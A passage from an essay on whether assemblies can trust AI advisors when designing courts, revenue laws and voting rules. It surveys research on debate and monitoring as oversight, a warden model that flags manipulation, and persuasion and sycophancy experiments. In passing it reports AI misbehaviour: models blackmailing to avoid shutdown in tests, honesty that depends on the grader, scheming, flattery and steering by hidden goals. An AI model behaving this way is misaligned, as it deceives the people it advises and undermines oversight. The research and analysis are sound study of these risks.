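Some later experiments used questions closer to politics, or didn't give the debaters a text hidden from the judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that judges evaluated disputed factual claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Human judges got 70.1% right after debates.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied what happens when judges start with mistaken beliefs. They tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and had about half begin with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Reading a debate raised the share of right answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single advocate made no real difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

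Debate therefore helped people even without any hidden text, but their 57.6% accuracy was not much better than the 50% they would get by guessing. With about a hundred people in each experiment, that difference could be chance. The result supports debate more as a way to weaken false beliefs, such as an assembly member's mistaken idea of how foreign courts work, than as a way to reach a reliable verdict.

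Results with model judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. An assembly that delegated the judging to another model couldn't assume that debate would improve that model's judgments.

Debaters can also win through rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in short detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or heavy emphasis on a first impression. Among 369 participants, the verdict shifted 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. Rhetoric that hasn't been selected this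 way may have a smaller effect, but training debaters to win also selects for rhetoric that works.

A judge may also be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's reasoning, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns. The paper proposes that models resolve their disagreements through a process based on human mediation. For the court, an agreed list of the points the two models still dispute could be more useful than a declared winner, because the assembly has to make the remaining choice anyway. But both models could still be wrong about the points on which they agree.

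*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research that compared debate with three other oversight methods across games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### When it is safe to accept one model's answer

Most people who consult an AI system hear from only one model. Zhang and colleagues use interactive proofs, an idea from computer science, to work out when a person can safely accept such a model's claim. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier repeatedly asks for details and checks them. Each passed check adds evidence. The verifier accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out.

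Adding checks makes false claims less likely to pass, but it does the same to true claims. Suppose a false claim can pass each check at most half the time, whatever the model answers. It can then pass five checks at most about 3% of the time. True claims can fail too, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If a true claim has a 95% chance of passing each check, it passes all five about 77% of the time.

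This guarantee needs a claim that is definitely true or false, and a known limit on how often a false claim can pass a check. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an organizer checks one of a conference schedule's J requirements at random, so a schedule that violates any of them will fail at least 1/J of the time. The assembly could check a revenue formula's payments to towns in much the same way.

The assembly could define "independent" precisely enough to make the claim that the court will still be independent in 2056 true or false, but no question it can ask today has a known chance of exposing the claim if it is false. Under the method's rules, the assembly would run out of time and reject the claim. It could still adopt the commission for other reasons, such as wanting both judges and legislators to have a say, but it shouldn't rely on the promise of thirty years of independence.

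The guarantee is a mathematical result that has not yet been tested with people. In simulations with a second model as the verifier, answers that were not revised under questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### How true statements can steer a judge

Even if a debate contains no false statements and ends with the right verdict, it can leave the judge with a distorted view of something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has several honest ways to win and can choose among them to advance another aim.

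For example, the assembly might ask two models to debate whether a commission of legislators and judges could deadlock. The correct answer is yes, and one model wins by describing five real deadlocks. It chooses only deadlocks that legislators caused, although judges caused just as many. The assembly reaches the correct answer but also becomes more inclined to remove legislators from the commission, even though nobody debated whether to do so.

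Holland and colleagues show this in a formal model of debate. The debater reports a series of probabilities, and an opponent can challenge any that are too far off. Small deviations fall within the permitted margin of error, so they don't make the debater lose. But if the debater keeps deviating in the same direction, the total information it conveys about an unrelated question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A longer debate may therefore check the main claim more thoroughly while giving the debater more room to steer.

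Their partial remedy has the opponent look for deviations that persist over several rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy they studied. In the deadlock example, the equivalent would be to ask who chose the five cases and from what list. No experiment in their paper shows a current model deliberately steering anyone. But a model trained on human approval might select its examples this way without aiming to steer anyone, if raters had tended to prefer answers that blamed politicians.

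### Why ten reviewers can count as fewer than two

If one critic might be wrong, it seems sensible to ask ten. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose n reviewers each estimate how good a design is. Their errors all have variance σ², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m independent reviewers would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

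m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ten reviewers and an error correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by 20%, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7 here. Three reviewers with an error correlation of only 0.1 have an effective number of 2.5, which is more than any number of reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 can reach.

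Measured correlations have been lower than 0.6 but substantial. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake.

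Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But the nine models were again equivalent to only about two independent models on a different task, in which they chose the better of two answers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. Errors correlated at up to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

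Nobody has measured the correlation for advice on constitutional courts. It could easily be higher than for pairs of sentences, because the models' training data includes so much of the same text about courts. The assembly would probably gain more from a reviewer with different information or motives than from an eleventh model. That reviewer could be a retired judge, for example, or the treasurer of a town that distrusts the government. The assembly could also ask each model to work from different evidence, although a model told to ignore a famous article may still have learned its conclusions during training.

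### Evaluating the advisor instead of the advice

All these methods examine the advice. Carlsmith distinguishes this output-focused evaluation from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced the output. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its contents or find out who wrote it and how. People usually do both, and rely more on the process when they can't judge the contents.

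Process-focused evaluation of an AI advisor is largely a question of whether good judgment on tasks people can check, such as finding contradictions in a statute, generalizes to tasks they can't.

Carlsmith expects this to be hardest in what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue because no experiment or proof will settle the matter. He mentions philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate, and rates humanity's record of evaluating such work as fairly weak. Most of the court question is conceptual in this sense. The health agency is closer to ordinary science because the region can test it in a trial. Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical work, and suggests using AI to do a great deal of it, including experiments on how well different oversight methods work.

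Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses what it would take to hand over AI safety work almost entirely to AI systems. The systems must not scheme, that is, pretend to be well behaved while pursuing their own aims. They must also apply their abilities faithfully to large, open-ended tasks that nobody can check, and have good judgment in fields where mistakes produce little or no feedback. People must still be able to correct them or shut them down. The essay suggests the level of top human experts as a reasonable target, but says that nobody knows what level is enough.

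An assembly needs less than this, because it can defer on some tasks and do others itself. Redwood Research also discusses partial deference, in which people make the strategic choices until AI systems are good enough at them. But if an assembly accepts a thirty-year prediction about its court because the advisor seems trustworthy, it is deferring on the kind of question for which the conditions are most demanding.

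Redwood Research proposes several ways to test whether good behavior carries over. One is to use a field that people understand well as a stand-in for one they don't. Developers would keep the field's known results out of a model's training data, then see how much progress the model made by itself. Another is to deliberately weaken the supervision. Developers could train one version of an advisor with feedback from constitutional scholars who had a month to study each answer, and others with feedback from law students who had a day or ten minutes. The scholars would then grade all the versions. If the advice got much worse as the feedback got weaker, developers would have little reason to trust the advisor on questions that even the scholars can't judge. If it hardly changed, they would have some reason for confidence, though the scholars could have missed a mistake that they and all the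 versions shared.

These tests are slow. Where checking is about as hard as doing the work, verifying a project that would take people several years might take them many months or years. The tests also assume that the model doesn't behave differently because it recognizes a test. Redwood Research mostly sets this problem aside, but the assumption is harder to accept after Højmark and colleagues found that a model's honesty came to depend on what it believed its grader rewarded. The region couldn't run such tests in its one year, so it would have to rely on results from developers or outside evaluators.

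Anthropic's results on generalization in 2026 were mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop models from behaving badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases much like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though advising someone is very different from facing a dilemma itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

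In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some kinds of training carried over much better than others. Advisors trained to understand the reasons for good conduct may therefore be safer than advisors trained only to pass particular tests. But researchers could tell that the training had worked because blackmail is easy to recognize as wrong. They have no comparable way to tell whether a model's judgment about courts has improved.

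### What each method can check

The table applies these methods to the advisor's recommendation of a mixed commission.

| Part of the recommendation | Methods that can check it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The laws and cases it cites are real and relevant | Decomposition, or a debate with verified quotations | Whether the advisor left out cases that point the other way |
| The draft covers ties, vacancies and boycotts | Decomposition and critique, plus repeated checks if the assembly can list every case | Situations that nobody thought of |
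| The comparison with other countries is fair | Critique, debate, and reviewers with different information | Causes that nobody recorded, and the effect of which true examples the judge saw |
| The court will stay independent for thirty years | None directly, though tests of how the advisor's judgment generalizes give weak evidence | Nearly all of it |
| The court should be this independent of elected politicians | None, though debate can set out the reasons on each side | The choice itself |

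The methods are strongest on the first two rows of the table. Most of the known errors in Congress and South Africa fall in those rows, so the methods could already prevent such mistakes. The table omits consultancy, in which the assembly questions a single model, because it adds little unless the assembly can verify the answers independently.

A recommendation that has passed all these checks may seem more reliable than it is. If the advisor tells the assembly that its proposal passed two debates and a review by ten models, members may reasonably conclude that the draft has no obvious gaps. But they may also become more confident in the thirty-year prediction, which none of the checks tested. The assembly could guard against this by asking for a separate account of the evidence for each row, instead of one overall confidence score.

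## Can an AI advisor talk decision makers into a design?

An advisor can get a design adopted without having a vote, by changing what decision makers know, want or consider possible. Economists have modeled this problem with human experts since the early 1980s. More recently, researchers have run large experiments on how chatbots change people's opinions, though mostly with members of the public rather than lawmakers.

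### What a biased expert can get across

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows something the decision maker doesn't and can lie without penalty. Suppose the region's assembly has to decide what share of business tax revenue its towns should pool. Some share x, between 0 and 1, would serve the assembly's aims best. Only the advisor knows x, and the assembly thinks every value is equally likely.

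In the textbook version, which MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes also use, losses are quadratic. If the assembly adopts a share a, it loses (a − x)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The advisor loses (a − x − b)², so it always favors a share that is b higher than the assembly's ideal, x. In this example, b is 1/20, or five percentage points.

Only vague reports from the advisor are credible. If the assembly believed exact figures, the advisor would do best to add five points to x. An assembly that expected this would subtract five, so the advisor would add ten, and so on. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the advisor reveals only which of several ranges contains x, and the assembly adopts the midpoint of that range.

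When x lies exactly on the border between two ranges, the advisor must be equally happy with either report. Its favorite share, x + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each range is 4b, or 1/5, longer than the one below it. If there are three ranges and the shortest has length L, then

L + (L + 1/5) + (L + 2/5) = 1.

This gives L = 2/15, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. Four ranges wouldn't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 6/5, so the advisor can send at most three distinct messages.

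| Best share for the assembly | Advisor's report | Share the assembly adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 13% | Low | 7% |
| 13% to 47% | Middle | 30% |
| 47% to 100% | High | 73% |

The assembly learns most when the advisor recommends little pooling, since that goes against its bias. A report of "high" covers more than half of all possible values.

Even though the advisor and the assembly disagree by only five points, the assembly's typical error (the square root of its average loss) is about 13 points, compared with 29 without advice. If they disagreed by one point, the advisor could send seven messages, and if they disagreed by 25 or more, the assembly would learn nothing. Both sides would do better if the advisor could bind itself to report honestly, so a reliable way to verify its honesty would help the assembly more than suspicion does.

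The expert in the theory adjusts its reports strategically, but a language model may not. If the model always recommended five points too much, an assembly that knew this could subtract five and lose no detail. The detail disappears only if the reports adapt to how people use them. Training on human approval could cause this, because it rewards whatever reports raters accept.

### If the assembly doesn't know about the bias

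An assembly that thinks the advisor is neutral will adopt the exact figure the advisor recommends. The advisor then recommends x + 1/20, and the assembly is five points off. An assembly that knows about the bias and allows for it does worse, with a 13-point error. In this example, the trusting assembly has the larger error only if the bias exceeds about 33 points.

However, the trusting assembly has lost control. The advisor gets almost exactly the share it favors, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms it has the real authority. An assembly that doesn't know about a bias can't know whether it is five points or fifty. The assembly's errors also all go in the same direction, so the towns that pay into the pool are worse off every time it takes advice.

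*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI advisor whose bias depends on the client. The advisor's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the client feels, so it tilts its advice toward what the client would like to believe. Clients who expect this can correct for the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice responds less to the facts. Clients who underestimate the tilt mistake some of it for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs.

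The distortion matters most when clients' preferences conflict with their beliefs. For example, a flattering answer could especially harm an assembly member who would like elected judges but suspects that elections would weaken the court.

### Four routes of influence

An advisor that favors a mixed nominating commission could influence the assembly without planning to manipulate anyone. It could argue for the commission, list four ways to appoint judges and leave out a fifth, or describe every option truthfully but select facts that make the commission look best. If the assembly's speaker already likes commissions, it could tell the speaker that a commission is a wise choice.

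Members can answer an AI advisor's arguments, but few will notice if its list of options omits one they have never heard of. Researchers have studied argument much more than the choice of which options to present.

### Argument in bulk

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

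Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point.

When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

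Developers can also train for persuasion with few resources. In one test, a small open model wrote at least twelve versions of each reply, and a reward model picked the one it rated most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, which was 4.6 points less than the models did, and professional canvassers moved opinions by 5.9 points less than the models.

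The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. A model limited to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching in the meantime.

Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If an advisor makes that many claims about foreign courts in 15 minutes, an assembly member will have to accept most of them unchecked or ask someone to spend days checking them.

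Persuasive chatbots can still inform people. The UK AI Security Institute found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, even when the chatbot had instructions to persuade. They improved about as much as people who searched the web. A member could therefore leave a conversation knowing more about courts and also more inclined toward the design the advisor argued for.

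### Options, framing and selected facts

A chatbot can sway people toward an option by describing it as the status quo. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that people chose an option more often when a chatbot described it this way, and less often when it described the alternative this way. The effect varied in strength and was absent in one scenario. The region has no constitutional court to serve as the status quo, but an advisor might have a similar effect by calling commissions "the usual model."

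Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, ran an experiment closer to what an assembly does. They asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants submitted a first allocation to a chatbot, discussed it, and then made a final one. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to lean liberal and others to lean conservative, without telling the participants.

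Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants who noticed the bias shifted about as much as those who didn't. Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget instead of only looking things up. However, the exercise didn't affect a real city's budget, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

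Economists distinguish cheap talk, in which experts can lie freely, from verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold facts but not lie, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains. Withholding doesn't work well against a listener who knows which facts exist. If the assembly knows its advisor has records of twenty commissions, and the advisor describes only six, members can assume the other fourteen did badly, so an advisor with a seventh success would have a reason to mention it.

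This defense works only if the assembly knows that there are twenty records. An assembly that has never studied foreign courts can't tell whether six examples are all there are. Honest debaters can steer a judge for the same reason.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Drafting with a chatbot can change the views of congressional staff even if they never debate a policy with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favor one side. It influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

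*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar result. In two experiments with 2,582 people, an AI assistant's autocomplete suggestions moved users' attitudes toward the position the suggestions favored. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the researchers think the shift happens because users in effect write the biased views themselves, which can change what they think. The suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

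*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who had written with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them replaced some of the work of finding ideas and words. The writers didn't notice any influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. An aide who accepts most of a chatbot's draft on judicial appointments also has the formal authority to edit it and may feel equally in control, even though the chatbot chose the issues the draft addresses.

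### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026) gives an example from tests with prompts that officials might plausibly write. A chatbot drafted replies to two German politicians' offices that both asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. It told the center-left office that the evidence favored strong regulation and the center-right office that it favored caution, stating medium confidence both times.

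AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the two emails also expressed different worries, one about powerful incumbents and the other about the cost of compliance, so the chatbot may have been responding to those instead. Either way, each office received an assessment of the evidence that matched its existing view, and neither could have known from its own reply that the other office had received a different one. Similar tests produced no reversal.

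An assembly could run the same check before trusting an answer. It could ask about the court several times, claiming to favor commissions in one prompt and elections in another, and see whether the advisor's assessment of the evidence changes. Egorov and Sonin show that varying a client's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently can reveal how much an advisor responds to the facts, even if nobody can change the facts.

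Flattery can affect behavior. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic chatbots with less sycophantic ones in conversations about personal conflicts. People who used the sycophantic chatbots were less willing to repair the conflict, yet they trusted the chatbots more and rated their answers more highly. The sycophantic chatbots also mentioned the other person less often. A flattering advisor on the revenue law might similarly say less about the towns that would lose money.

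The largest test of decisions, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), was more reassuring. Its 1,500 participants faced a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or judging a public policy. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they had not. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper had predicted the opposite.

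Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the rest of the advice. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than people were used to, the effect shrank but didn't reverse. It was also smaller among people who seldom use AI, which fits the theory's distinction between clients who know about a bias and those who don't.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. One compared flattering AI with less flattering AI, and the other compared it with no AI, so flattery could make advice worse without making it worse than no advice. The chatbot made people more accurate in tasks with right answers, but convergence isn't always an improvement. If members of an assembly converge on one way to appoint judges, the convergence alone doesn't show whether they have learned something or adopted the model's preference.

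### The appearance of objectivity

People often change their answers when an AI system gives a different one. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the system's answer was different, and in 0.3% of those where it was the same. The system was biased, and the participants' judgments became more biased as they used it.

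Decision makers often defer to algorithmic advice selectively. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* found that participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, but tended to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Officials may therefore scrutinize advice least when it fits what they already believe.

Trust in an advisor also doesn't guarantee influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, and also more sycophantic, but they donated about the same amount in all three conditions. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, by contrast, a model explicitly instructed to raise money for a charity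 got people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. An advisor's instructions may therefore matter more than how trustworthy it seems.

On constitutional questions, an AI advisor's neutral tone can hide how much its answer depends on people's choices. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), warn judges and other officials that the technology's "appearance of objectivity is potentially deceptive". They asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide the questions in two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. The models largely agreed with each other, but their answers depended heavily on how the question was framed. Both models also reversed themselves in every case when given standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could have made.

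Newer models may hold their positions better, but Coan and Surden's main argument would apply to them too. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which value judgments in constitutional interpretation can move from one person or stage to another but never disappear. An assembly that asks which appointment method best protects judicial independence has already ranked independence above accountability to voters. If it asks only for the best method, the model has to supply a ranking, and members may mistake that ranking for expertise.

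In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh found that many guidelines advise users to check a chatbot's output without specifying what the check should involve.

### Do the experiments apply to legislators?

Legislators should be better protected against persuasion than survey participants because they have staff who can check claims, opponents who will attack a weak argument, and usually weeks or months to think. No published experiment appears to have tested whether talking with an AI advisor changes what legislators or senior officials decide. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) is close in subject, but it compares models' reasoning with the stated reasons for Romanian bills and doesn't measure effects on legislators.

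*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence that survey experiments exaggerate how persuasive AI is. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, they instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation openly devoted to persuasion. The researchers estimate that these effects would shift a yes-or-no vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points.

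The hidden persuasion had little effect partly because it seldom happened. Although the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt more conversations about economics, 40% of the participants with the persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force people to discuss politics.

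That protection doesn't extend to an assembly that asks its advisor how to appoint judges, because the assembly starts the conversation itself. A smaller test in the same study fits this situation better. Participants were paid to discuss social media with chatbots, some of which were instructed to present it favorably while the rest gave a balanced view. The favorable chatbots moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

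Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is more reassuring for elections, where voters can change their minds before the next one, than for constitutions. The assembly votes on the court once, and the court will remain even if most members later return to their earlier views.

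Staff, opponents and time help more with some questions than with others. Opponents will probably scrutinize the revenue law harder than the court, whose flaws may hurt nobody for years. Staff may consult the same model as the members they advise, and the assembly has only a year for all three designs. Senior politicians also use chatbots themselves. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said that he often uses them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he hadn't used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

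### A second model that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that works during the conversation. A second model, the warden, reads each exchange and sends the user a private message if it detects possible manipulation. The warden can't see the first model's private reasoning or block its replies.

In the study, 120 people made four decisions with an AI system's help: whom to hire, how much access to give a coding agent, which strategy to present to a company's board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four decisions, the system had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. People made the choice that served this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Some would presumably have made that choice without any steering, so the 65.4% figure overstates how often the steering worked.

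The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it monitored, which is encouraging for an assembly that can't find a second advisor as capable as the first. The warden also succeeded where general warnings about biased autocomplete had failed, perhaps because it commented on particular messages while the user was still deciding. But the tasks were very different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

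The warden also made people warier of honest help. When the first model had no hidden goal, the share of users who made the appropriate choice fell by 8.6 percentage points. If those averages held for the region, the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with a manipulative advisor and cause about nine per 100 with an honest one through false alarms. It would therefore do more harm than good if fewer than about one in five conversations were manipulative.

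The warden helped least with hiring, where it reduced the manipulative system's success by 19 points, which wasn't statistically significant. It too often misclassified discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. Choosing how to appoint judges involves a similar discussion, though in the hiring test the researchers knew which candidate was weaker.

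## Whose values does the advice carry, and does everyone get the same advice?

Any design an advisor recommends favors some values over others, even if a warden can warn the assembly that the advisor is steering it. Voting rules are the clearest example, because mathematicians and economists have proved what such rules can't do.

Suppose the region decides to elect a governor and asks its advisor for a voting rule. Three candidates run, and 100 voters rank them.

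| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ames | Brook | Cole |
| 35 | Cole | Brook | Ames |
| 25 | Brook | Cole | Ames |

The same ballots elect a different governor under each of three rules. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, Ames becomes governor. If the top two go to a runoff, Cole beats Ames by 60 to 40. If the winner must beat each rival one against one, Brook wins, because 60 voters prefer Brook to Ames and 65 prefer Brook to Cole. The first rule favors a candidate with a large, committed following, while the last favors one whom most people can accept. No further information about the voters would show which of these matters more.

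### What the theorems rule out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. No method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet all three of these conditions for every possible set of rankings: if every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too; the collective order of any two options depends only on how voters order those two; and no single voter dictates the result.

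Counting first choices violates the second condition. If Cole withdraws, Cole's 35 supporters move to Brook, who then beats Ames by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about Ames and Brook. Comparing candidates two at a time satisfies that condition but may not produce a ranking. If a third of voters rank the candidates Ames, Brook, Cole, another third Brook, Cole, Ames, and the rest Cole, Ames, Brook, then two thirds prefer Ames to Brook, two thirds Brook to Cole, and two thirds Cole to Ames.

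Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem about honesty in the 1970s. It covers any rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots without using chance, and under which at least three candidates could win. Under such a rule, either one voter dictates the result or some voter will sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. In the runoff above, Ames's supporters get Cole, whom they like least. If eight of them rank Brook first instead, Ames drops out with 32 first choices to Brook's 33, and Brook beats Cole by 65 to 35. The theorem does not apply to the second-price sale of the ferry license because the bidders' preferences have a known form, in which every company would rather pay less.

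Some rules can still be better than others under the theorems. If the candidates lie on a line from left to right, and voters prefer those nearer to their own position, majority votes between pairs of candidates give a consistent ranking (ties aside). An advisor can explain which condition each rule gives up and how often that would matter in the region. But someone has to decide which condition to give up. The assembly can't avoid that decision by voting on three rules, because it would first need a rule for that vote.

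Leaving that decision to an advisor only moves it elsewhere, according to Coan and Surden's law of conservation of judgment. In their test on the Supreme Court cases, both models upheld abortion rights and affirmative action when the prompt named no interpretive method. Both ruled the other way when told to apply originalism, which reads the US Constitution as the public understood it when it was adopted. If a model's training settles which voting rule is best, the region's voters can't vote out the people who trained it.

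### What models favor when there is no right answer

Different models can make very different choices. Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), describes a test in which the design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. They agreed on less than 10% of the races. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

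The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit of ordinary ChatGPT accounts, found much milder effects. In the audit, 160 Americans asked the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, apparently through differences in emphasis. These results are preliminary and the shift is tiny, but two members of the assembly who ask the same question may each get an answer slightly closer to their own politics.

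Tests in Europe mostly place models at or somewhat left of the center. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which asked models to predict votes in the European Parliament, found a left-centrist bias in all of them. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots all tended to favor certain Danish parties when asked how to vote. In Sweden, six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favored no single party and usually ended up near the middle, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. The middle is also a political position, and Sweden's may be far from that of other countries.

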